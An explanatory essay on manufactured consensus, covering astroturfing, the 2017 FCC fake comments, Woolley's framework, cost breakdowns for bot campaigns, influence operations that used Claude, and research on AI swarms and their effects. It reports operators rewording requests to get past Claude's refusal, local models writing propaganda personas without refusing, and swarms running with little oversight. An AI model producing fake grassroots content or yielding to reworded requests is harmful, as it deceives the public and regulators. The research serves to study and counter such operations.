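# Manufactured consensus: faking popular agreement with bots, false accounts and generative AI

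## What manufactured consensus is and where the idea comes from

Manufactured consensus is an illusion of popularity or agreement, created so that real people or institutions will respond to it as if it were genuine. Typically a few people control many voices. These may be invented, such as a social media account in the name of a person who does not exist, or taken from real people, such as a letter to a regulator in the name of someone who never saw it. Political campaigns, governments, companies and individuals acting alone have all used the technique.

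Writers on the subject tend not to distinguish between how much false agreement someone can produce, how many real people see it, and whether it changes what anyone thinks or decides. A million fake accounts, for example, may post messages that no real person sees.

### What makes agreement false

Manufactured consensus misrepresents how many people hold a view. Inventing ten thousand residents who warn that a new road will bring traffic is manufactured consensus even if the warning is correct. A politician who lies on television under their own name is not faking anyone's agreement. Neither is a company that runs an advertisement with its logo on it, because viewers can see that one party is speaking and has paid to do so.

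Template campaigns are easy to confuse with manufactured consensus. A union may email its members a letter to send to an agency, which then receives thousands of identical texts, each from a real person who decided to send it. The Administrative Conference of the United States' *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021), a report on how federal agencies take public comments, separates such "mass comment campaigns" from "malattributed" comments, which carry the name of someone who did not submit them, and treats comments written by software as a third category. Identical wording is therefore a poor test of manufactured consensus. A better test is whether the comments give a false impression of how many people are speaking or how independent they are of each other.

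Campaigns are hard to classify when the participants are real people but don't speak independently. If a campaign pays several hundred people to post from a script and none of them mentions the payment, the number of people is accurate, but readers are misled into thinking that each one came to the view alone. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) coins the term "cyborg propaganda" for a related arrangement that combines verified human accounts with automation, and argues that the line between grassroots activism and automated influence operations is collapsing. That may be too strong, since forged signatures remain easy to classify, but some campaigns do fall between the two.

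An older word for much of this is astroturfing, which means making an organised campaign look like spontaneous support from ordinary people. Merriam-Webster's entry for *astroturfing* quotes a *New Scientist* article that traces the term to Lloyd Bentsen, then a senator from Texas, in 1985. Insurers were fighting a plan to tax fringe benefits and the growing value of life insurance policies. According to the *Washington Post* story reproduced in Word Histories' *‘Astroturf’* (2021), they spent more than $5 million and generated 1.6 million pieces of mail to lawmakers. Much of the audience saw through the campaign. Bentsen remarked that a Texan could tell grass roots from AstroTurf, the artificial grass. A fuller version of his remark, which Barrett (2004) posted to a linguists' mailing list in *Astroturf*, adds, "This is generated mail." Many of the legislators writing the tax bill called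 the campaign overkill.

A bot is a social media account run wholly or partly by software, and a sockpuppet is a false identity used by a person who hides their real one. One account can be both at different times, because the owner of an automated account can log in and post by hand. Coordinated inauthentic behaviour means accounts working together while misleading others about who they are or that they are connected. Synthetic consensus is apparent agreement among voices generated by AI, usually by a large language model (LLM), the kind of text-generating system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Its most autonomous form is the AI swarm, a set of AI-controlled accounts with lasting identities that pursue a shared goal, vary their messages and adapt to responses with little human oversight.

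### The net neutrality comments

The best-documented large-scale case predates the generative tools. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) moved to repeal its rules on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all content equally, without blocking it, slowing it or charging more to speed it up. The FCC took public comments, as federal agencies must, and received more than 22 million. In May 2021 Letitia James, the New York Attorney General, published an investigation that found nearly 18 million of them were fake, as Arbel reported in *New York Attorney General* (2021).

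About 8.5 million of the fake comments supported repeal. Broadband for America, an industry group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on the campaign that generated them, or roughly fifty cents each. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reports that the group hired six lead generators, firms that collect and sell consumers' contact details. The firms were supposed to offer people rewards such as gift cards for joining the campaign, but instead they attached real consumers' names to comments without asking them.

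The people paying for a fake campaign needed to know little about how it was run, as one chain of subcontractors shows. Broadband for America hired a consultancy, which hired a second company, which hired a small Californian advertising firm. That firm claimed to have signed up more than 1.5 million people. According to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"*, investigators found that it had copied about 1.4 million names from records stolen in a data breach and recycled most of the rest from an earlier FCC proceeding. Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments* mentions a comment in the name of a Long Island man who had been dead for seven years. James's office said the organisers had ignored red flags, but it found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, and so did not find that the companies had broken New York law. Three of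 the lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million. Three more firms paid $615,000 in later settlements (Insurance Journal, 2023).

There were also fake comments in favour of keeping the net neutrality rules. A 19-year-old college student used automated software to submit 7.7 million of them under made-up names, nearly as many as the industry's $4.2 million campaign produced. Another 1.6 million came from a source that investigators never identified. By these figures, fake comments for net neutrality outnumbered those against it.

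The case combined identities, messages and amplification, as most later ones do. The identities were stolen or invented. The messages were the weak point. Farrell and Schneier, in *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming*, attributed the scheme's detection to its relative crudeness and warned that AI was making it possible to generate comments that seem genuine. Amplification came from press outreach, social media campaigns, coordinated filings by the industry and by economists, and half a million fake letters to Congress.

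The last part was an audience that takes volume as a sign of opinion. Ajit Pai, the FCC's chairman, did not need persuading to support repeal, so the industry planned to give him a number he could cite to other people. Internal documents described the aim as giving him "volume and intellectual cover" for repeal. An industry executive who had once chaired the commission wrote in an email that the group wanted Pai to be able to "talk about the large number of comments supporting his position." The FCC voted for repeal in December 2017, but this is not evidence that the comments influenced its decision.

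*Filtering Out the Bots* (Singel, 2018) used about 800,000 comments that the data scientist Jeff Kao had separated from the form letters and fraud campaigns by their distinct wording. Of these, 99.7% opposed repeal, although the docket had looked like a close contest by raw volume. The figure is not equivalent to a poll result, because people who write to a regulator in their own words are unusually motivated, and the filter also drops real supporters of either side who signed a template.

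### From consent to consensus

The phrase "manufacturing consensus" comes from Samuel Woolley, who has studied political bots since 2013, when he began a doctorate at the University of Washington and started working with Philip Howard on what they called computational propaganda. *Political Communication, Computational Propaganda, and Autonomous Agents* (Woolley and Howard, 2016) defined this as social media platforms, autonomous software and big data assembled to manipulate public opinion. Woolley later defined it more simply as the use of automation and algorithms on social media to manipulate public opinion. Computer scientists and policymakers of the time often treated bot traffic as a nuisance to clear away, and Woolley and Howard wanted social scientists to study it as politics.

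Woolley and Guilbeault (2017), in *Computational Propaganda in the United States of America*, then gave "manufacturing consensus" its early definition: creating an illusion of significant online popularity in order to build real political support. They theorised that this works through a bandwagon effect, in which people back a candidate because others seem to, but their evidence only partly supports the theory. Woolley had spent about nine months around the 2016 presidential campaigns, interviewing bot makers, strategists and party officials. A Republican National Committee employee whom they call Jane told him that bots were a common tactic at every level of politics, but also a waste of money, because "likes and retweets don't equal votes." Woolley and Guilbeault also analysed some 17 million tweets from the first eleven days of November 2016 and found bots in the core of the retweet networks.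 This finding, which depends on automated bot detection whose accuracy researchers dispute, shows that bots were well placed to reach people, but not that they changed anyone's mind.

The book, *Manufacturing Consensus* (Woolley, 2023), followed six years later from Yale University Press. It draws on eight years of ethnographic research among the people who build, combat and experience these campaigns. Woolley told Hendrix (2023), in *Samuel Woolley on Manufacturing Consensus*, that before 2016 bot makers talked freely because they were proud of their work. Later he found former employees of political campaigns through LinkedIn and spoke to people in prison for this kind of activity. His sources bragged a good deal, he says, and part of the job was separating their claims from what had happened.

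The title of Samuel Woolley's *Manufacturing Consensus* plays on *Manufacturing Consent* (1988), in which Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky argued that American mass media lead the public to accept the views of the elites who control them. Their "propaganda model" describes five filters that determine which news gets through: media ownership, advertising, the sources journalists rely on, "flak" (organised complaint against unwelcome coverage), and anticommunism or some other common fear. Woolley adds a sixth filter, the automated and anonymous manipulation of social media, according to Park's (2026) review, *Samuel Woolley, Manufacturing Consensus*.

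The addition changes the model significantly, because owners and advertisers get their power over news from money and institutions, whereas almost anyone can run fake accounts. The 1988 model had no place for a propagandist like the student with 7.7 million comments. This is why Woolley says that propaganda has been "democratized", though in Democracy Paradox's *Samuel Woolley on Bots, Artificial Intelligence, and Digital Propaganda* he said he uses the word "in a bit of a tongue in cheek way." He does not mean that everyone now has equal power, since states and hired firms still have more resources. He noted in the same interview that Twitter moved the advantage back towards those who could pay when it began restricting free access to its programming interface.

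The goal also differs. Consent in the older sense means that the public comes to accept something, whereas consensus in Woolley's sense requires only that people believe others already agree. Woolley thinks consensus is the more powerful of the two.

### The three levels

Woolley describes producing that belief as a process on three connected levels. It starts with tools: bots, sockpuppets and, more recently, paid "nanoinfluencers" (real people with fewer than about 10,000 followers). These accounts follow, like and repost until a person or an idea has high engagement counts.

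Those numbers then influence the platform's ranking algorithms, which select what to recommend or list as trending. The algorithms rely on measured activity, so they count false activity that escapes detection the same as real activity. Woolley stresses that many fake accounts are built to push a topic into the trending list, not to argue with anybody. People often tell him that no bot could fool them, and he answers that the accounts were never meant for them. Once the topic is trending, the platform itself shows it to users who had no part in the campaign.

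Journalists add the last level. A reporter on a deadline sees a topic trending, takes it for public feeling and writes it up, perhaps embedding posts from accounts that nobody has checked. The story then appears under a news organisation's name, a process Woolley calls information laundering. Bot makers told him their goal was to get a well-placed person to repeat the message. Coverage also prompts real people to search and post online, which raises the numbers again. This is presumably why Woolley compares the whole process to an ouroboros, the snake that eats its own tail.

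Woolley's standard early example is the 2010 special election for a US Senate seat in Massachusetts. A small Tea Party group in Iowa built automated accounts that made it look as though hundreds of people were calling Martha Coakley, the Democratic candidate, anti-Catholic, a damaging charge in that state. Ordinary users and influencers repeated the claim, then newspapers did. Coakley lost, though nobody has shown that the accounts caused her defeat. A second example is from the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida. According to Woolley, bots and sockpuppets converged on a hashtag alleging that the student David Hogg and his classmates were "crisis actors", people hired to play victims. Later that day the claim was trending at the top of YouTube's home page, and several outlets reported on it.

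Both campaigns began with fake accounts and reached the news. Most campaigns presumably do not get that far, and the framework does not include an estimate of how many stop at the first step, where fake accounts inflate a number but no algorithm picks it up and no reporter notices it.

### Objections, and Woolley's answer

Park's main criticism is similar. Park writes that because Woolley declines to quantify bot activity, it is sometimes difficult to judge how large these campaigns are compared with organic political movements, and that supporting bot-detection data would make the vivid anecdotes easier to generalise from. Park also finds that the book focuses on established platforms such as Facebook and X, with comparatively little on TikTok, generative AI, deepfakes or the complexities of encrypted messaging apps.

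Woolley made this choice deliberately. He told Hendrix that whether propaganda swung a vote or elected a president is the wrong question. He also considers it unanswerable on social media, where anonymity lets people conceal what they do and it is hard to follow one strand of propaganda across many sites. He prefers to ask who makes propaganda, with what intent, and how it affects particular groups. He sees clear harm to journalists and activists in countries such as Turkey, Libya and Myanmar, where people in power have used bots and sockpuppets to attack them until some left the platforms.

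This is a good defence of interviewing propagandists, who know things that no dataset of posts contains, such as who paid and what the client asked for. It answers Park less well. Harassment that drives a reporter offline is a real effect, but it works by intimidation and needs no bandwagon. Scale is also separate from effect, since researchers can ask how many people saw a campaign without claiming to know whether it changed their votes. People who sell influence for a living are poor witnesses on whether campaigns change votes.

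Woolley has since filled some of the gap on generative AI. In early 2023 he was fairly calm about it, saying that ChatGPT had not surprised him, that its output had "detectable tells" and that there is always a person behind a bot. For *Generative AI, propaganda, and digital authoritarianism*, Beacken, Trauthig and Woolley (2026) conducted 93 in-depth interviews in Bolivia, Hungary, India, Nigeria, Tunisia and Turkey about how political elites use the technology. They found that local political, economic and social conditions shaped its adoption more than its technical capacities did. The elites were fitting it to their existing propaganda habits, which differed from country to country.

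## How fake agreement is produced and what generative AI changes

In most documented operations that use generative AI, as in those from Woolley's latest interviews, people keep an old method that works and use a model for one or two steps. They choose a claim and an audience, obtain identities, write messages that don't look alike, post them and inflate their engagement counts, and then adjust to the response.

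### The steps, before and after AI

The people running a campaign still decide what it will claim, even when they use an LLM. Broadband for America, for example, wanted net neutrality repealed before it hired anybody. Generative AI has had more effect on how campaigns choose their audience. Dividing an electorate by district or religion used to take a team of analysts, but a model can now help build the whole targeting system from census and voter records. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a Malaysian operation that used Claude to help build such a system.

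An LLM can invent a name and a life story for a fake account, and an image generator can supply a face, but neither can supply a phone number. Most platforms require one because they text a code to each new user, so vendors keep thousands of SIM cards and sell the codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science* by Anton Dek, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues, tracked the prices for more than 500 platforms. Over the year to July 2025, a code cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in Britain, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The researchers attribute the high prices to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules.

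Some of these prices rise before elections. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of codes rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. The researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram. They think this is because Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to a visible phone number, so an account posing as a local needs a local number, while a Facebook account registered in Russia can post about an American election without most users noticing where it was registered.

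Writing used to take the most labour. In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Musser (2023) collected scattered facts about pay and output at Russian troll farms, offices where staff post under false identities. One of them, Cyber Front Z, expected 200 comments a shift in 2022 and offered an undercover reporter between $1.41 and $2.78 an hour. Staff with such quotas save time by pasting the same text repeatedly, which makes a campaign easier to spot. An LLM can reword a talking point as many times as the operator likes. In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) calculated that a model would be worth using even if only a little over one in five of its drafts was usable, provided a person could read five posts in the time it takes to write one.

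A propagandist who rents a model from a company risks a ban, so Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, tested four small models that run on ordinary hardware. Each played eight personas, such as a sarcastic far-rightist and an empathetic moderate, in 180 threads from a Reddit debating forum. They wrote 11,520 replies and never refused. When a persona had to answer a counter-argument instead of an opening post, the share of far-left and far-right replies that counted as extreme rose from 42–64%, depending on the model, to 69–85%. The replies kept to their personas well, with median scores above 4 out of 5, but the judge was another copy of one of the four models, and no human rated the replies. The scores are evidence of consistency, but we can't infer much from them about whether a reader would have believed the replies.

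Software was posting and inflating engagement counts long before LLMs. An earlier study that Dek co-wrote found that about €10 buys some 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments for a typical post. For these tasks, LLMs have mainly been used to write the software that controls the accounts.

Staff used to adjust a campaign to the response by looking at the numbers and rewriting the script. A model can also answer people one at a time. In an operation that Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition movement, the operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then hold live conversations with his contacts in his name. Redirecting a whole campaign based on its results is harder, and the evidence that models can do this without people comes from simulations.

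### What fifty posts cost

A simple model puts most of these steps on one scale:

total cost = accounts × cost per account + posts × (writing cost + posting cost) + supervision

This example prices 50 posts on X, each from a different account so that they seem to come from 50 people. An account costs $0.10, the average price of a verification code for X, and software does the posting at negligible cost. A paid writer costs $0.44 a post, which is Musser's average (the range is $0.06 to $1.91). An LLM costs $0.0024 a post, the 2023 price of about 40 tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge) from GPT-4. The example assumes that the writer needs no supervision, that every LLM draft is usable, and that a person can check drafts four times as fast as they could write them, so checking costs $0.11 a post.

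| | Paid writer | LLM, drafts checked | LLM, drafts unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Writing | $22.00 | $0.12 | $0.12 |
| Posting | about $0 | about $0 | about $0 |
| Supervision | $0 | $5.50 | $0 |
| Total | $27.00 | $10.62 | $5.12 |

Writing falls from four-fifths of the total cost to about 2% or less. The model's exact price hardly matters, because the 50 posts would still cost only $1.20 at ten times the 2023 rate. The remaining costs are the accounts and the time spent checking drafts. Musser used wide ranges instead of the single numbers in this example, and also found that labour is the main cost once a person reviews the output. Musser estimated that a highly reliable model could cut the cost of content by up to 70%.

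Buying attention costs even more. Two hundred fake comments on one of the 50 posts would cost about as much as the entire campaign with checked drafts, and more than eighty times the cost of generating all 50 posts with the model. On WhatsApp, where a code averages $1.02, the accounts alone would cost $51.

The account figure is also a minimum, because it covers only the verification code, and codes often fail. When the Cambridge team tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large provider's codes worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. But one account can post many times, so a long campaign can lower its cost per post until the platform suspends the account and the operator has to buy a replacement. There is no account cost where made-up names are enough, as they were for the student who flooded the FCC with comments in 2017.

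### Three operations that used Claude

Anthropic can see a campaign while someone is still building it, which platforms and outside researchers seldom can. But its report covers only operations that used Claude and that Anthropic caught, and the company chose them because they were notable. Once the content leaves Claude, Anthropic relies on other people's research to find out what happened to it.

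The Kenyan case is the simplest. One operator repeatedly asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 tweets that would look like spontaneous grassroots comment. Many praised Opiyo Wandayi, the energy minister, for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others said the opposition was breaking apart ahead of the 2027 election. The operator supplied the topics, talking points and hashtags, often with drafts. Claude turned these into posts of the right length, and in several sessions added a button that copied the whole batch. The operator also used the same template to advertise retail brands, with a link in every fifth post. Anthropic judged that the model mainly gave the operator volume and the appearance of authenticity.

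Anthropic traced a larger network to the French digital advertising agency LKM Company. The network had about 70 false news sites, each with a matching X account, and more than 250 other X accounts that commented on the stories. Claude wrote some articles from scratch and rewrote others from real journalism, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of invented journalists.

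People at the agency had set the format of the articles, including their exact length and number of internal links, and had chosen which countries to target, mainly the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Anthropic says the slant depended on who was paying, although it could not confirm who the customers were. The best clue to their identity is a set of 318 articles about Congo, which typically took the government's side.

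In the Malaysian case, Claude built many of the tools. Anthropic linked the operation to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that sold access to it as a service. The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to make dashboards that ran about 1,000 fake X accounts. They also had Claude build a targeting system for all 222 parliamentary constituencies, organised around race, religion and royalty. For a false news site called Malaysia Pulse, they had Claude rewrite other outlets' reporting. A dashboard setting controlled how many fake views each target would receive, and one request was for a million views on the prime minister's account. At the market price above, a million fake views would cost roughly €110.

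The operators decided whom to promote and whom to smear. Claude refused some requests, including after it identified one fabricated dossier as material for political defamation. The operators then softened their wording and carried on. Their own dashboard recorded millions of views and likes for one senior official, but Anthropic could not verify these numbers. Anthropic placed the Kenyan operation in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts, and the other two operations in the second-lowest.

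### One site before and after it adopted an LLM

None of these cases has an earlier period without AI for comparison, but *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines one that does, DC Weekly, a fake American news site that belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023 its operators copied articles almost word for word, mostly from The Gateway Pundit, a partisan American site, and RT, the Russian state broadcaster. From 20 September they used an OpenAI model to rewrite stories, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. The date is unusually firm because some articles were published with the model's notes still in them, including remarks on the political slant that the prompt had requested.

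Wack and colleagues analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023 and found that the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day after the switch. They used the busier part of the earlier period as the baseline because the site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have exaggerated the effect. The range of topics also seems to have widened. The average diversity score per article, which is higher when an article's content is spread over more topics, rose from 0.29 to 0.45. However, this average measures the mix of topics within each article more directly than the range of topics across the site.

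To test quality, they showed a sample of American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from each period, and analysed 880 responses. Articles from both periods moved readers towards the author's thesis, with no significant difference between the periods, and readers found the site about equally credible in both cases.

The site had previously copied articles, which costs almost nothing, so savings on writers can't explain the extra output. More likely, rewriting gave the site more to publish, because it could now adapt stories from outlets with the wrong slant or in the wrong language. The site also used the model to score stories for importance, presumably to help choose which to run. Wack and colleagues say they cannot rule out other internal changes at the same time. A larger budget is one possibility. Still, the output came from a working propaganda outlet, which makes it better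 evidence on production than a laboratory test.

### AI swarms

In all of these operations people directed the work, even where software did most of it. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a January article in *Science*, describe what could happen if they mostly stopped. In their definition, the agents in a malicious AI swarm not only share a goal and run with little oversight but also keep a memory, adapt in real time and can work across platforms. They then name five capabilities that matter for influence operations:

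- **Fluid coordination.** One person could run thousands of personas that adapt locally and synchronise with a central node only from time to time.
- **Mapping and infiltration.** Agents could chart who is connected to whom, pick out receptive communities and tailor appeals to them.
- **Human-level mimicry.** Varied language, faces and posting rhythms could get past detectors that look for accounts behaving alike.
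- **Self-optimisation.** A swarm could test very large numbers of small variations in a message and spread the ones that work.
- **Constant presence.** Agents could stay in a community for long periods and shift its conversation gradually.

Parts of this already exist in real operations. The Iranian opposition network used a shared agent with long-term memory files, which let it keep producing content without a person directing each session. In Bangladesh, one person in a rural district ran a program that used Claude to generate fabricated news in fixed batches of 15 headlines, 3 stories and 15 image prompts, while a second script queued the finished videos on YouTube months ahead. This setup needed minimal oversight, but scheduling videos so far ahead left little room to adapt in real time.

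*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) reported in October that there was no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. It describes four levels of autonomy: AI-assisted writing, coordinated personas under human direction, campaigns in which agents adapt with reduced supervision, and swarms that revise their own intermediate goals. The Kenyan tweets belong on the first level. The French and Malaysian networks fit best on the second, because even a thousand accounts are not a swarm if people decide what the accounts do.

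The evidence for the third level comes from simulations. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) at the University of Southern California and partner universities built an artificial social network of 50 LLM agents. Ten were told to promote a candidate and a hashtag, and the other 40 played ordinary users. When the ten knew only their goal, 82% of their re-shares went to one another's posts. Telling them who their teammates were raised this to 96%. Letting them review results and vote on strategy every five rounds produced 94%, so knowing their teammates had about as much effect on this kind of coordination as planning together.

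Voting brought in somewhat more outside attention. Ordinary agents re-shared each campaign post an average of 0.75 times when the campaign's agents had only a shared goal, 1.02 times when they knew their teammates, and 1.19 times when they voted. Comments stayed flat, and the audience did not become more diverse. There were only three runs of each version, and the ordinary agents were LLMs too, so the experiment is much better evidence that agents can organise themselves than that people would follow them.

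*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a campaign on a far larger scale, with 1,000 AI operators and 10,000 simulated civilians. The campaign had ten phases, from reconnaissance to evaluation, and each run was compared with a matched run without operators. Over 13 such pairs, the campaign raised trust in Russia and support for eating insects by 0.13 each on a scale from 0 to 10. In a separate set of 13 pairs, it lowered trust in public institutions by 0.34.

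These shifts depend on a rule that the researchers wrote. Each time a civilian encounters a relevant post, an LLM judge rates how persuasive it is. The program then calculates the change in opinion by multiplying that rating by the civilian's trust in the source, a discount for repetition and several other factors. Persuasive posts therefore move opinion by design. The simulation also had one operator for every ten civilians, a ratio that few real campaigns could approach. Olejnik and colleagues state that the results do not estimate real-world persuasion. They did demonstrate that the software can run a whole campaign and record which post led to which change. A further run with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators showed that it still works at that size.

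In their October paper, Schroeder and colleagues expect mixed operations in the near future, before autonomous ones. Models would supply volume, translation and variation, and people would supply judgement, local knowledge and accounts that others already trust. One reason is that models still perform much worse in many African languages than in English. Even grammatical text can miss the local politics entirely, so a campaign in those languages needs, in practice, someone who lives there.

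## Whether apparent agreement changes opinions and decisions

Fake agreement has an effect only when real people or institutions respond to it. They may take it as evidence, fall silent because of it, or simply count it.

### From apparent to real agreement

People often treat other people's views as evidence. Someone who knows little about a proposed tax and sees that nearly every comment opposes it may reasonably suspect that the commenters know something. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of how people use advice from several AI systems at once, calls this informational conformity and distinguishes it from normative conformity, going along with a group to gain acceptance or avoid the social consequences of disagreeing.

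People who think they are in the minority may also stop voicing their views. Others then hear those views less often, and more of the people who hold them fall quiet, a process called the "spiral of silence". Public debate can shift this way even if private opinions stay the same.

Faked agreement can influence institutions without changing anyone's mind, because institutions count messages. A regulator can't interview thousands of people who write in, so the number of messages becomes a rough measure of public feeling or, as with the net neutrality comments, a figure to cite.

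The first of these effects depends on the voices being independent. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 50% chance of being true, and any one commenter is right 60% of the time. A single comment in favour multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, raising the reader's estimate to 60%. Ten independent comments in favour multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times, to about 58 to 1, or 98%. If one person wrote all ten, they are worth no more than one comment, and the reader's estimate should be 60%.

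A reader who thinks there is even a 1% chance that one person wrote all ten comments should be only about 74% confident that the claim is true. Unanimity is itself a sign of copying, because ten copies always agree, while ten independent people who are each right 60% of the time would all endorse a true claim only 0.6% of the time. Known fakery therefore also makes real crowds less credible. Dylan Plummer, a Sierra Club campaigner, says in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* that the more AI-written public comments there are, "the less credible all comments in general will become."

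Schroeder and colleagues expect people to overestimate how much they can learn from a consensus among AI agents, and then to add to that consensus by sharing it.

### Experiments on people

There is good evidence that a small amount of fake approval attracts real approval. For *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor ran a five-month experiment on a news site similar to Reddit. As soon as a comment appeared, they gave it one false upvote, one false downvote or no vote. MIT News reports that the experiment covered 101,281 comments. The next person to see a falsely upvoted comment was 32% more likely to upvote it, and its final rating was 25% higher on average. False downvotes attracted some further downvotes, but other users more than cancelled these out with upvotes.

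The effect appeared for politics, business, and culture and society, but not for economics, IT or general news. It came partly from people changing their judgement and partly from more people voting. Duncan Watts, a researcher on social influence who was not involved, asked whether the asymmetry between upvotes and downvotes was just a feature of a generally positive site. According to Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit*, some of 93,019 posts received random votes in a similar test on Reddit, and a single vote again had a big effect on the score four days later. These experiments are directly relevant to fake likes but are weaker evidence about political beliefs, since upvoting a comment takes almost no effort and doesn't commit the voter to anything.

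Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle (2021), in *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation*, showed pro-Russian astroturfing comments to 2,353 people and measured their political opinions and how certain they were. The comments changed opinions. In a companion study, Zerback and Töpfl found that a few such comments were enough to bias readers' perceptions of public opinion.

Both studies also tested three kinds of warning. The only one that worked rebutted the specific arguments readers were about to see, but its protection had gone after two weeks. EU vs Disinfo, a European Union project on Russian disinformation, notes that people soon forgot the warning. Such warnings are hard to use in practice because whoever writes them must know what the fake comments will argue and repeat the warnings regularly.

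Recent experiments replace the human crowd with AI agents. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) reviews earlier work with robots, which gave mixed results. Several teams repeated Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people went along with a group's obviously wrong answers. One team found significant conformity to robots and another did not. In a third study, children conformed but adults tended to resist.

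*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Participants interacted with human and AI partners over many rounds and could adopt the expressions their partners used. They resisted expressions they thought came from an AI but were drawn to those close to the group norm. As the share of AI agents grew, the group's expressions became more alike and the pressure to conform increased. A real campaign hides its use of AI, so if people don't detect it, the campaign would keep this pressure and avoid much of the resistance. But adopting an expression is quite different from changing a political opinion.

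*An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) is closer to real conditions in one respect, because it does not tell participants which statements are from AI. It places 25 participants on a grid, where they read their neighbours' statements, then revise their own. However, the discussion question is deliberately not about divisive politics, and the AI participants get much the same instructions as the people, so they do not all push one side. A better test of manufactured consensus would hide a coordinated AI majority in a discussion of an issue people already care about.

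### Simulated majorities

Two simulations suggest that false majorities can have large effects. *Are social bots a real threat?* (Ross, Pilz and colleagues, 2019) modelled the spiral of silence with simulated people who decide whether to speak according to which opinion seems to be winning around them, using rules based on evidence of how individuals behave. Over time one opinion came to dominate the discussion, and bots making up as little as 2–4% of participants could determine which one. A scholar named Klinger gives the same range in an article from Freie Universität Berlin. Joachim Trebbe, a media researcher at the same university, considers the risk manageable because professional journalists can filter out what bots promote, but Woolley's examples include journalists who passed it on.

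*LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, May 2026) simulated the public with 200 LLM agents given the opinions and habits of real Reddit users. He, Shen and colleagues added 80 agents that always argued against the initial majority and let them all talk for 50 rounds. Opposition to capitalism ended at 35%, compared with 2% in a run without the added agents. Opposition to abortion rose from 7.5% to 20%, while opposition to feminism hardly moved, from 0% to 0.5%. When the 80 agents were removed after 10 rounds, opinion on abortion returned almost to where it would have been without them, but when they were removed after 30 rounds, the shift lasted.

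The two models differ on how few agents are enough to shift opinion. He and colleagues saw no detectable effect from adding 5 or 20 agents, although 20 is about 9% of the combined population. Yet in another run, a single agent whose posts reached all 50 simulated users raised opposition to abortion from 10% to 43%. In this model, agents' reach matters far more than their number, so the platform's ranking algorithm matters more than the size of the botnet.

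Neither simulation measures an effect on real people. Ross and colleagues programmed their simulated users to fall silent, so their result shows what would happen if people behaved that way in a network like theirs. The LLM agents in the newer study are not reliable stand-ins for people either. Most of them started out opposed to Brexit, but after 50 rounds with no added agents, 81% expressed no clear position, which is not how real arguments about Brexit ended. A ratio of 80 agents to 200 users is also far higher than most campaigns could manage across a platform, although it might be possible in a small forum.

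### Russia's 2016 Twitter operation

The best field evidence is about the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation whose staff posed as Americans on social media during the 2016 US presidential election. For *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023), Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in several waves during the campaign and linked their answers to the posts that had appeared in their feeds.

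By a rough estimate, 32 million Americans had at least one of the operation's posts in their feeds, but 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about 4 posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The median user had none from the Russian accounts. Strong Republicans, who mostly supported Donald Trump already, had about nine times as much exposure as Democrats or independents.

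Eady and colleagues then compared each person's views before and after. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in positions on eight issues, in how far apart people thought the candidates were, or in voting. They estimated that exposure changed the vote for Trump by −0.18 percentage points (90% interval −1.15 to 0.78). Another measure, which also counted people who stayed at home or voted for a third party, gave −0.4 points. The upper end of the first interval is about the size of Trump's margin in Wisconsin, 0.77 points, so the study cannot exclude an effect of that size there. To win the election, Hillary Clinton would also have needed to win other states, where Trump's margins were larger.

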